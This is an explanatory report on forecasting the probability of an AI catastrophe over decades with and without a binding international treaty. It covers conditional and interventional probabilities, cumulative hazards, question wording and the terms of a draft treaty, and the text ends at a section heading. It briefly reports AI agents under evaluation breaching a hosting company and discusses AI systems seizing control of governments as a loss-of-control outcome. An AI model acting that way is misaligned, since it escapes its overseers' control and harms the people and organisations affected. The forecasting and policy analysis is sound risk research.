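# Forecasting the Probability of AI Catastrophe over Decades, With and Without a Treaty

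## The question and the bodies that try to answer it

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm above a stated threshold by a stated date. Forecasters and AI researchers have published many such estimates, most of them about a single future in which events take their course. A government weighing an international agreement needs estimates for two futures. It might ask an expert body how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next fifty years if development continues unrestricted, and how likely if the leading countries bind themselves to restrict it.

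In this report, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. The horizon is the date by which the catastrophe must have happened for the forecast to count as true. A treaty means a binding international agreement that restricts the development of the most capable AI systems, such as the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit. The experts compare two futures, the no-treaty case and the with-treaty case.

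For the decision whether to sign, the gap between the two answers matters more than either answer. Suppose one panel puts the risk at 14% without a treaty and 13% with one, while a second panel puts it at 4% and 1%. The first panel describes a far more dangerous world. But the treaty removes one percentage point of risk there and three points in the second panel's world, so the calmer panel gives the government more reason to sign. Let p0 be the probability of catastrophe without the treaty, p1 the probability with it, L the loss from a catastrophe, and K everything the treaty costs, including benefits of AI that arrive late or never. A government that weighs expected losses signs if

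(p0 − p1) × L > K.

The probability of catastrophe without a treaty, p0, is the most risk that a treaty could remove. The probability with a treaty, p1, is the risk that the government must still prepare for by other means. The difference, p0 − p1, could be negative if, for instance, a treaty drove development into secret programmes with fewer precautions.

Subtracting one probability from the other also cancels some of a panel's errors. If the members overestimate both probabilities by the same number of percentage points, the gap is still right. If they instead double both, so that 4% and 1% become 8% and 2%, the gap doubles and only the four-to-one ratio is still right.

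### What the probabilities mean

The probability in a forecast of AI catastrophe over decades is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. It can't be an observed frequency, because the coming decades will happen only once. A person whose degree of belief is 14% regards $14 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Two informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetical mistake. Their records over many questions can still show who forecasts better, since when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen.

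A conditional probability is the probability of one event among only those futures where another event happens. If C stands for catastrophe and T for a treaty, the definition is

P(C | T) = P(C and T) / P(T).

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, with a treaty in 300 of them. If catastrophe follows in 24 of those 300, the probability of catastrophe given a treaty, P(C | T), is 8%. If it follows in 98 of the other 700, the probability without a treaty is 14%. Across all 1,000 futures there are 122 catastrophes, or 12.2%. A panel asked only "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" should answer 12.2%, the weighted average of the two probabilities. The difference between 8% and 14% may not be the treaty's effect, because futures with a treaty may differ from the rest in other ways.

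Panels usually report the median, which is the middle forecast when they are ranked from lowest to highest. If five members answer 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3% and the mean is 14.9%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it also hides that one of the five members thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

Medians also behave badly under subtraction, which is awkward given what a treaty decision needs. Take three members:

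| Member | No treaty | With treaty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| B | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| C | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 1 point |

The two medians differ by five points, but the median reduction that members expect is one point. A government that receives only the two medians cannot calculate the second figure, so it should ask for each member's pair of answers.

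### How small yearly risks add up

An annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. With a constant hazard h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, and the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

At a risk of 0.3% a year, the probability of a catastrophe within fifty years is 1 − 0.997^50, or about 13.9%. Adding fifty risks of 0.3% gives 15%, which is slightly too high because a first catastrophe in year 12 rules out a first catastrophe in year 13.

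| Annual hazard | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 13.9% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

At a hazard of 0.3% a year, the risk of catastrophe is about 1.2% during a government's four-year term and about 13.9% for people who live through the next fifty years. A treaty that halved the hazard throughout would cut the fifty-year risk to 7.2%, but only about 0.6 points of that 6.7-point reduction would come in the first four years. The government that signs would bear many of the treaty's burdens.

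A cumulative forecast can also be converted back into an annual hazard, which helps when two panels have used different horizons. A forecast of 10% over 75 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.14% a year, or 6.8% over 50 years. This assumes that the danger is spread evenly. Someone who expects nearly all of it in the first two decades, while societies are still adjusting to very capable systems, would give almost the same figure for 50 years as for 75. When the hazard changes over time, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of getting through each year and subtracts the product from one to get the total probability.

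### Who makes such estimates

Forecasting panels come closest to answering the government's question. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *About FRI* that it builds panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. It also produces conditional policy forecasts, which compare outcomes under different policies. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments popularized the term "superforecaster", meaning a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so. Not enough time has passed to test whether that skill extends to fifty-year forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead lets anyone enter a probability and combines the entries.

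In a Delphi study, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over several rounds. In surveys of AI researchers, hundreds or thousands of people who publish in the field receive the same questionnaire. These surveys reach far more specialists than a panel does, but most respondents have no forecasting record and spend only a few minutes on the question.

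Two further bodies assess evidence on behalf of governments. The first, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces a series of reports commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England. The latest is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a representative to its advisory panel. The report's task is to synthesise the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, not to collect a probability from each contributor.

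The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. Because Bengio leads both bodies, a government should not count them as two fully independent opinions.

In the executive summary of its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not say how likely this is. Bengio told reporters at the launch that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. That statement is true whether the risk is 0.1% or 60%, so a government cannot use it to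 work out how much a treaty is worth.

The panel took the same position in a September brief about an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel explains that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control and does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

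The panel's method probably explains much of this reticence. Ressa said that members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, The National reported in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A probability on which experts differ many times over would have trouble meeting that requirement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including how far AI helps non-state groups towards biological and chemical weapons and whether governance instruments work in practice. The latter is the treaty half of the government's question, and the panel calls the evidence on it thin.

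Yet the panel does not object to expert forecasts as such. Its chapter on the economy cites a study that polled economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for annual US productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2%, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% in a scenario of rapid AI progress. The second figure is a conditional median, like a forecast that assumes a treaty, except that the condition is rapid AI progress. The panel adds that the great majority of the disagreement was within scenarios, meaning that experts who accepted the same assumptions about AI still disagreed about the results. A panel forecasting outcomes with and without a treaty should expect similar disagreement, even if it specifies both cases precisely.

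A government could still put the question to the UN. The panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and its next annual report will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to its page for the *Preliminary Report*. But its mandate excludes military AI, so a government would need another source to estimate the risk of catastrophes that begin with a military system.

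### Treaty-making at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but officials have not described the talks as covering limits on development. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its contents as an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

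Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, and that the two countries' competition for supremacy would not affect the agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

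The main new instrument in the United States is the September White House accord, which leading technology executives signed and which does not bind any government. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in late November. He wants the framework within a year. Mediafax reported in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* that the summit sought common principles that countries could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same meeting that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, according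 to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Diplomats have got further towards binding text on autonomous weapons, but progress is slow. Discussions began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially inhumane arms. The Future of Life Institute reported in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) that ministers and UN officials urged states in September 2026 to open formal negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. Shortly afterwards, Goldberg discussed a "recent setback" to those efforts with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

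*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states usually begin cooperating through narrow measures rather than a treaty. Its examples are computing thresholds, tests before release and incident reporting, which are already appearing in several countries' laws and guidelines. If this is right, the no-treaty case will include a good deal of regulation, and a treaty will add less.

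Foreign-policy specialists are not hopeful either. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that more than 80% of respondents expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Respondents saw a deal between the US and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. The survey does not estimate the probability of a treaty.

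On 4 July 2025, the Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. In October 2024 it had shown 20%, 30% and 37%, so the forecast hardly changed in nine months. Both sets of figures predate the 2026 summits, which could move a forecast either way, since the two governments now have a standing dialogue but the American president publicly rejects international regulation. The question also counts any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so an agreement that only set up monitoring would resolve it as yes. The chance of a US–China treaty that restricts development must therefore be lower than whatever figure the site shows.

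## Wording the question and specifying the two cases

A government can use the gap between p0 and p1 only if every panel member forecasts the same thing. The members need to know how much harm counts as a catastrophe, what role AI must play to count as the cause, and by what date the catastrophe must happen. They also need a written description of both futures, because "with a treaty" and "unrestricted" can each mean several things.

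### How much harm counts

Panels have set the threshold for an AI catastrophe anywhere from 50 deaths to the near-extinction of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts who regularly answer questions alongside superforecasters and members of the public. One survey question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and another used a threshold of 10% of humanity killed within five years.

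*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, defined a catastrophic outcome as one that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated long-run dangers, also asked about human extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors.

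Five imaginary disasters show how far apart these thresholds are:

| Disaster | 50 deaths or $100bn | 1m deaths or $100bn | 10% in five years | Under 5,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI controller fails and a blackout kills 300 people | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI-run cyberattack on banks costs $150 billion and kills nobody | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An epidemic that AI helped to design kills 40 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
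| An AI error starts a nuclear war that kills 2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems take permanent control of every major government, and few people die | No | Perhaps, as intangible harm | No | No |

The 10% threshold is so high that a war three times as deadly as the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's people, would fall short of it. But if the threshold is low enough to count both a 300-death blackout and the end of humanity, the loss L in the government's inequality has no single value. Many of the smaller disasters could also come from existing AI systems, which a treaty on new development might not shut down. LEAP's median expert gave the 50-death event a 62% chance by 2050, but gave a catastrophe that meets the 10% threshold only a 5% chance, even if AI advances rapidly.

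The last row of the table is the most serious omission. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) regard AI systems that permanently disempower humanity as the greatest danger, and think extinction would plausibly follow. Some people who fear disempowerment don't expect extinction. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of losing control of AI at 20%, but one thinks mass death would follow in half of those cases and the other in a twentieth. They will answer a question about deaths with 10% and 1%, and a reader will wrongly conclude that they disagree about the chance of losing control.

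Saeri and colleagues dealt with this by placing ten kinds of harm on one five-point scale. They concede that the points may not match across kinds, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million. LEAP pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths, while the Delphi study pairs the same sum with a million, so the implied dollar value of a life differs 20,000-fold. A $50 billion loss has no level on the Delphi scale, because the fourth level stops at $10 billion and the fifth starts at $100 billion. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* also applies the fourth level to authoritarian takeovers. Since either deaths or money can qualify an outcome as catastrophic, the study's headline probabilities don't show which of the two the experts had in mind. A separate question about loss of control avoids these problems.

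The 10% threshold should exclude ordinary deaths, which number about 60 million a year, or nearly 4% of humanity over five years. The five-year window misses slow disasters. If AI killed 2% of people each year, it would kill 9.6% in any five years and never reach the threshold, yet after thirty years it would have killed 45% of those alive at the start. Without a window, though, a panel would have to add up decades of scattered accidents, so the window is probably worth keeping as long as the government knows that it excludes a gradual decline.

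### When AI is the cause

LEAP's catastrophe question covers only disasters that AI directly causes, and its panellists disagreed about what that excludes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some argued AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. AI will probably be present in most future catastrophes, as the first group argued, because armies and laboratories will use it for routine work, as they use computers now. But routine use, such as ordering an army's fuel, does not make AI the cause of a war.

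Under a stricter test, a catastrophe counts only if the death toll would not have passed 10% without the AI systems involved. An engineered epidemic counts if its makers could not have built the virus without AI, but not if they already had the skill and only used a chatbot to tidy their notes. A war counts if a president retaliates because an AI warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile.

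The test is hard to apply when one country attacks another to stop it from taking the lead in AI, because the war would not have happened without AI even though no AI system did anything. A question could also exclude every disaster in which an AI system followed an authorised person's orders, but then it would not count a billion deaths caused by an army's autonomous weapons following orders.

Categories of AI risk overlap too. Saeri and colleagues separate people's use of AI as a weapon from the dangers of AI capabilities themselves, but acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding up the probabilities for their 24 categories would therefore count some disasters twice.

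For a treaty decision, it also helps to ask about catastrophes from any cause. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose lets its parties sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is building forbidden AI. If such a strike led to a nuclear war, a billion people might die without AI having killed anyone. A question restricted to AI would miss those deaths, and the treaty would look like a success. The question would also miss deaths from a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have helped doctors stop. An all-cause question includes these side effects. Risks that the treaty doesn't affect, such as an asteroid impact, add equally to the forecasts with and without it, so they cancel when the government subtracts one from the other. LEAP asks experts both the AI-only and the all-cause question, so they can evidently answer both.

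### By what date

Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, while LEAP asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. If a treaty mainly delays dangerous AI, its estimated benefit can depend on the forecast's end date. Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, brings a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. It arrives in 2035 without a treaty and in 2065 with one, but nobody uses the extra thirty years to make it safer. The treaty then cuts the risk of catastrophe before 2050 by ten percentage points but leaves the risk before 2080 unchanged. If researchers halve the danger during the delay, the treaty cuts the risk before 2080 by five points.

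A panel should give probabilities for several dates. The question must also specify whether an epidemic counts if it begins a month before one of those dates but causes most of its deaths afterwards. The simplest rule is to count it only if the death toll passes the threshold by that date.

### What the treaty contains

If the with-treaty case is described only as "a strong AI treaty", each member will imagine a different one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is detailed enough to prevent that. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as an example for governments to revise, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

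The United States and China lead the agreement. They are the first members of its Executive Council, where decisions need consensus and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries join as ordinary parties. A country that stays outside cannot buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from the parties unless the technical staff grant an exception.

The draft's central limit applies to training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Parties prohibit any training run that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. Developers had already passed that limit by 2025, when training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People may keep using existing models, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.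 For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to the technical staff and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so each party must place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in facilities open to inspection within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size, which a hobbyist might hide, would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

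The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make the training limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Parties therefore prohibit work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered chips, and better AI chips. Work on applications such as drug discovery may continue.

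The parties check on each other through inspectors, cameras in data centres, their own intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. They also offer asylum to whistleblowers. A party can request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must open it within 24 hours once the Executive Council agrees. But the Council acts only by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. A forecaster who overlooked that clause might overestimate the treaty's effect.

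The agreement has no end date. A party can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it later works towards superintelligence, the other parties may use force against it. Scher and colleagues admit that such deterrents can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons.

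The with-treaty case also needs a starting date. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they also think progress in AI could weaken it. By 2035, there would be more chips in more places, and existing models might already be dangerous to run. A forecast for a treaty that starts in 2028 is therefore of little use for the same treaty starting in 2035.

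### Signed, in force and obeyed

When countries sign a treaty, they announce that they intend to join it. The treaty is in force once it legally binds them, usually after enough of them have ratified it at home. Countries may still violate a treaty that is in force.

A treaty can take years to enter into force after countries sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The deadlines in the draft AI agreement run from entry into force, but none of its fifteen articles covers signature, ratification, or how many countries must join before it takes effect. A panel using the draft has to add these terms. If the agreement took as long as START I to enter into force, parties that signed in 2028 would not have to put their chips under monitoring until 2031.

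Invented figures show the effect on a forecast. Take 100 equally likely futures in which countries sign a treaty, and assume that the risk without one is 14%:

| What happens after signature | Futures | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty never enters into force | 30 | 14% |
| It enters into force, but an important party cheats or leaves | 30 | 10% |
| It enters into force and the parties obey it throughout | 40 | 3% |

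The average risk is 8.4% across all 100 futures, 6% in the 70 where the treaty enters into force, and 3% in the 40 where the parties also obey it. Compared with the 14% risk without a treaty, the same beliefs therefore give a reduction of 5.6, 8 or 11 percentage points, depending on which condition the question specifies.

The best condition for the main question is that the treaty is "in force on a stated date". The forecaster then judges how well the parties will comply and how long the treaty will last. "Signed" includes many futures in which the treaty does nothing. "Obeyed" makes the treaty look most effective, but a government can't choose that outcome, because it can obey the treaty itself but has limited influence over everyone else. A follow-up question can assume full compliance, which helps the government estimate how much the risk could fall with better inspections.

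### What "unrestricted" means

The no-treaty case can vary as much as the treaty case, though it seems simpler. Taken literally, "unrestricted development" means no rules at all, so governments would have to repeal the laws that already restrict it, and no large country proposes this.

Under a second reading, today's rules stay in place and none are added. In the Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and take no further measures aimed at AI risk. Saeri and colleagues compared this scenario with one of "pragmatic mitigations", which the business school MIT Sloan describes as reasonable measures that are worth their cost. The difference between the two scenarios measures the value of sensible precautions in general, of which a treaty would be only one.

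The third reading includes whatever governments and companies would do without a treaty, and both have already begun to act. Anthropic, an American AI company, voluntarily held back its Mythos model. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a LEAP survey shortly before the order, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. A no-treaty case with similarly narrow wording could leave out government actions that greatly affect the risk.

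Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% with a treaty. Without one, she puts it at 20% if there are no rules, 14% if governments keep today's rules unchanged, and 11% if governments respond as she expects. The treaty's estimated effect is 15, 9 or 6 percentage points, depending on which no-treaty case is used. A campaigner for the treaty could quote the largest figure and an opponent the smallest, although both come from the same forecaster's honest answers.

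A government that declines to sign will face the third scenario, so the treaty should be compared with that one. The with-treaty case should also allow for national laws, including the possibility that governments relax them because the treaty seems to make them unnecessary.

The two cases also need to cover weaker agreements. If the no-treaty case excludes all international cooperation, a future with a US–China channel for reporting AI accidents fits neither case. It is better to define the no-treaty case as one without a binding limit on AI development, so that it includes weaker agreements.

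The wording must also make clear whether the no-treaty case allows later treaties. A government that refuses to sign in 2028 may sign in 2035 after an accident. If the no-treaty case allows this, both cases include part of the treaty's benefit, and the difference between them understates it. Excluding later treaties makes the comparison easier to interpret but overstates the harm of waiting. A government deciding whether to sign now or in ten years should ask about a third case, in which it signs in ten years.

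### How far wording moves the answers

Changing only the form of a question can change people's answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a clear example from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

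The institute changed the response format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the two medians which change mattered more. The respondents were members of the public, who may have had no settled view. Experts' answers might be more stable, but a panel should check this. If a treaty lowered a panel's estimate from 5% to 4%, the reduction would be one percentage point. If it lowered the estimate from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 20 million, the reduction would be 1 in 60 million, which is too small to justify the cost of almost any treaty.

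Changing the concept a question asks about can matter as much as changing its format. In an exchange below the post, its author cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". A member of the LEAP team replied that the two terms may not mean the same thing. If they differ, it was reasonable for the answers to differ too, but anyone who quotes a single date still has to say which question it answers.

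The post mainly criticised a question from LEAP's first survey. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. The panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, shortened this to a 23% chance of the scenario itself.

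The critic's first objection was that the choices included no option for someone who expected progress to stall. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The three options might therefore have pulled such a person's expectations upwards. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario and that the panellists could understand this. The critic thought the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, while some panellists, according to the author, thought it had already come true.

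Only an experiment could settle that disagreement, for instance by giving half the panel a scenario in which progress stops. The author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and defended the three scenarios as a compromise between being complete and keeping the survey short enough for people to answer carefully.

The critic later made a stronger objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect a 23% share, but only the first is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario.

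The LEAP author defended the method because it lets organisers reward forecasters on questions with no clear-cut outcome, but agreed to add the "best matching" qualification. By 2 December 2025 the institute had also rewritten the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. The new wording described the data correctly, but the probabilities were still missing because the survey had not asked for them.

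A treaty panel should ask directly for the probability of a catastrophe. It can randomly assign half its members to answer in percentages and half in odds, and report any difference between the two groups. Members should be free to use decimals, since someone who rounds 0.8% and 0.3% to whole numbers will report 1% and 0%. Each member should estimate the probability both with and without a treaty, and half should see the with-treaty case first.

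### A model pair of questions

The wording below follows these choices and includes an instruction for members to hold the rest of the world fixed. Without it, they might infer that a frightening event had pushed governments into the treaty.

> **Definitions.** A catastrophe happens if AI kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of any period of five years or less. The period must begin on or after 1 January 2028, and the deaths must pass 10% by the date in the question. People who would have died in the same period anyway do not count.
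>
> AI kills people if they would have survived had the AI systems involved not existed. It makes no difference whether those systems acted on their own, malfunctioned or followed a person's instructions. Deaths in a war that countries fight over AI count only if they also meet this test.
>
> **No-treaty case.** From 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2077, no binding international agreement limits the training of AI systems or research on them. Governments and companies otherwise do whatever you expect them to do. They may pass national laws, control exports, pause their own projects, set voluntary standards and warn each other about accidents.
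>
> **With-treaty case.** On 1 January 2028 a treaty enters into force between the United States, China, every member of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and at least 80 other countries. Taiwan applies the same rules under a separate arrangement. The parties agree to:
>
> - prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP;
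> - require inspectors' approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
> - place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring within 120 days;
> - prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
>
> The treaty has no end date, and a party may leave on twelve months' notice. The United States and China must both approve any inspection of a suspected site. The attached text gives the remaining terms. Whether the parties will obey the treaty, change it or leave it is for you to judge. National laws and voluntary measures may continue alongside it.
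>
> The world on 1 January 2028 is the same in both cases apart from the treaty. In particular, the treaty's adoption should not be taken as evidence of an accident or a change in AI technology.
>
> **Question 1.** In the no-treaty case, what is the probability of a catastrophe by 31 December 2037, by 31 December 2052 and by 31 December 2077?
>
> **Question 2.** In the with-treaty case, what is the probability of a catastrophe by each of the same three dates?
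>
> **Question 3.** In each case, what is the probability, by each date, of each of these outcomes?
>
> - More than 10% of the people alive at the start of any period of five years or less die from disasters of any kind, whether or not AI is the cause. People who would have died in the same period anyway again do not count.
> - AI systems control the governments or armed forces of countries with more than half of the world's people, and people have no realistic prospect of taking that control back.

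## Why a forecast given a treaty is not the treaty's effect

Under the model questions, panel members may not treat the treaty's adoption as evidence about the rest of the world. A careful forecaster would otherwise do so, because governments sign such treaties when they fear AI or when they trust each other enough to make a deal, and both fear and trust are related to how dangerous the world is.

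A conditional forecast, P(C | T), is the probability of a catastrophe (C) in only those futures where a treaty (T) comes about. An interventional forecast, P(C | do(T)), is the probability of a catastrophe if someone brought the treaty about from outside and left everything else as it was. The government wants to know what its signature would change, so its p1 is P(C | do(T)) and its p0 is P(C | do(no T)).

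*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) uses a firing squad to show the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it. A captain signals the riflemen either to shoot a prisoner or to let him go, and they normally obey. If an onlooker sees that one rifleman, Bob, has not fired, she can infer that the captain signaled for release and that the prisoner is alive. If she instead takes Bob's rifle away beforehand, she can infer nothing about the captain's signal from Bob's not firing, and the other riflemen may still kill the prisoner. Balke and Pearl represent this intervention by deleting the equation that normally determines what Bob does and fixing his action directly. To estimate a treaty's effect, a forecaster similarly removes the influence of governments' reasons for signing, assumes the treaty is signed, and works out what follows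 from the treaty alone.

The captain is a confounder, a factor that affects both the condition and the outcome. In a treaty forecast, a confounder is anything that affects both whether a treaty comes about and whether a catastrophe happens.

### A useful treaty that looks harmful

In this invented example, AI progress is equally likely to turn out fast or slow. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. A treaty halves the risk in either case. Fast progress alarms governments, so they conclude a treaty in 60% of the fast futures but in only 5% of the slow ones. Across 4,000 futures, the numbers are:

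| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a treaty | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Catastrophes among them | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Futures without a treaty | 800 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| Catastrophes among them | 80 | 38 | 118 |

The conditional forecast is 4.7% with a treaty (61 out of 1,300 futures) and 4.4% without one (118 out of 2,700). A government that compared these figures would conclude that the treaty slightly raises the risk, although it halves the risk in every future where it exists. The treaty looks harmful because 92% of the futures with a treaty have fast progress, compared with 30% of the futures without one.

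If all 4,000 futures had a treaty, there would be 100 catastrophes in the 2,000 fast futures and 20 in the 2,000 slow ones, so the interventional forecast with a treaty is 3%. If none had a treaty, there would be 200 and 40, so the interventional forecast without one is 6%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points.

The two kinds of forecast use the same risks and differ only in how they weight them:

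P(C | T) = 5% × 0.923 + 1% × 0.077 = 4.7%

P(C | do(T)) = 5% × 0.5 + 1% × 0.5 = 3%

The conditional forecast weights each speed by its share of futures with a treaty, while the interventional forecast uses its share of all futures. If treaties were equally likely at both speeds, the weights would match, and so would the forecasts.

### Confounders that flatter a treaty

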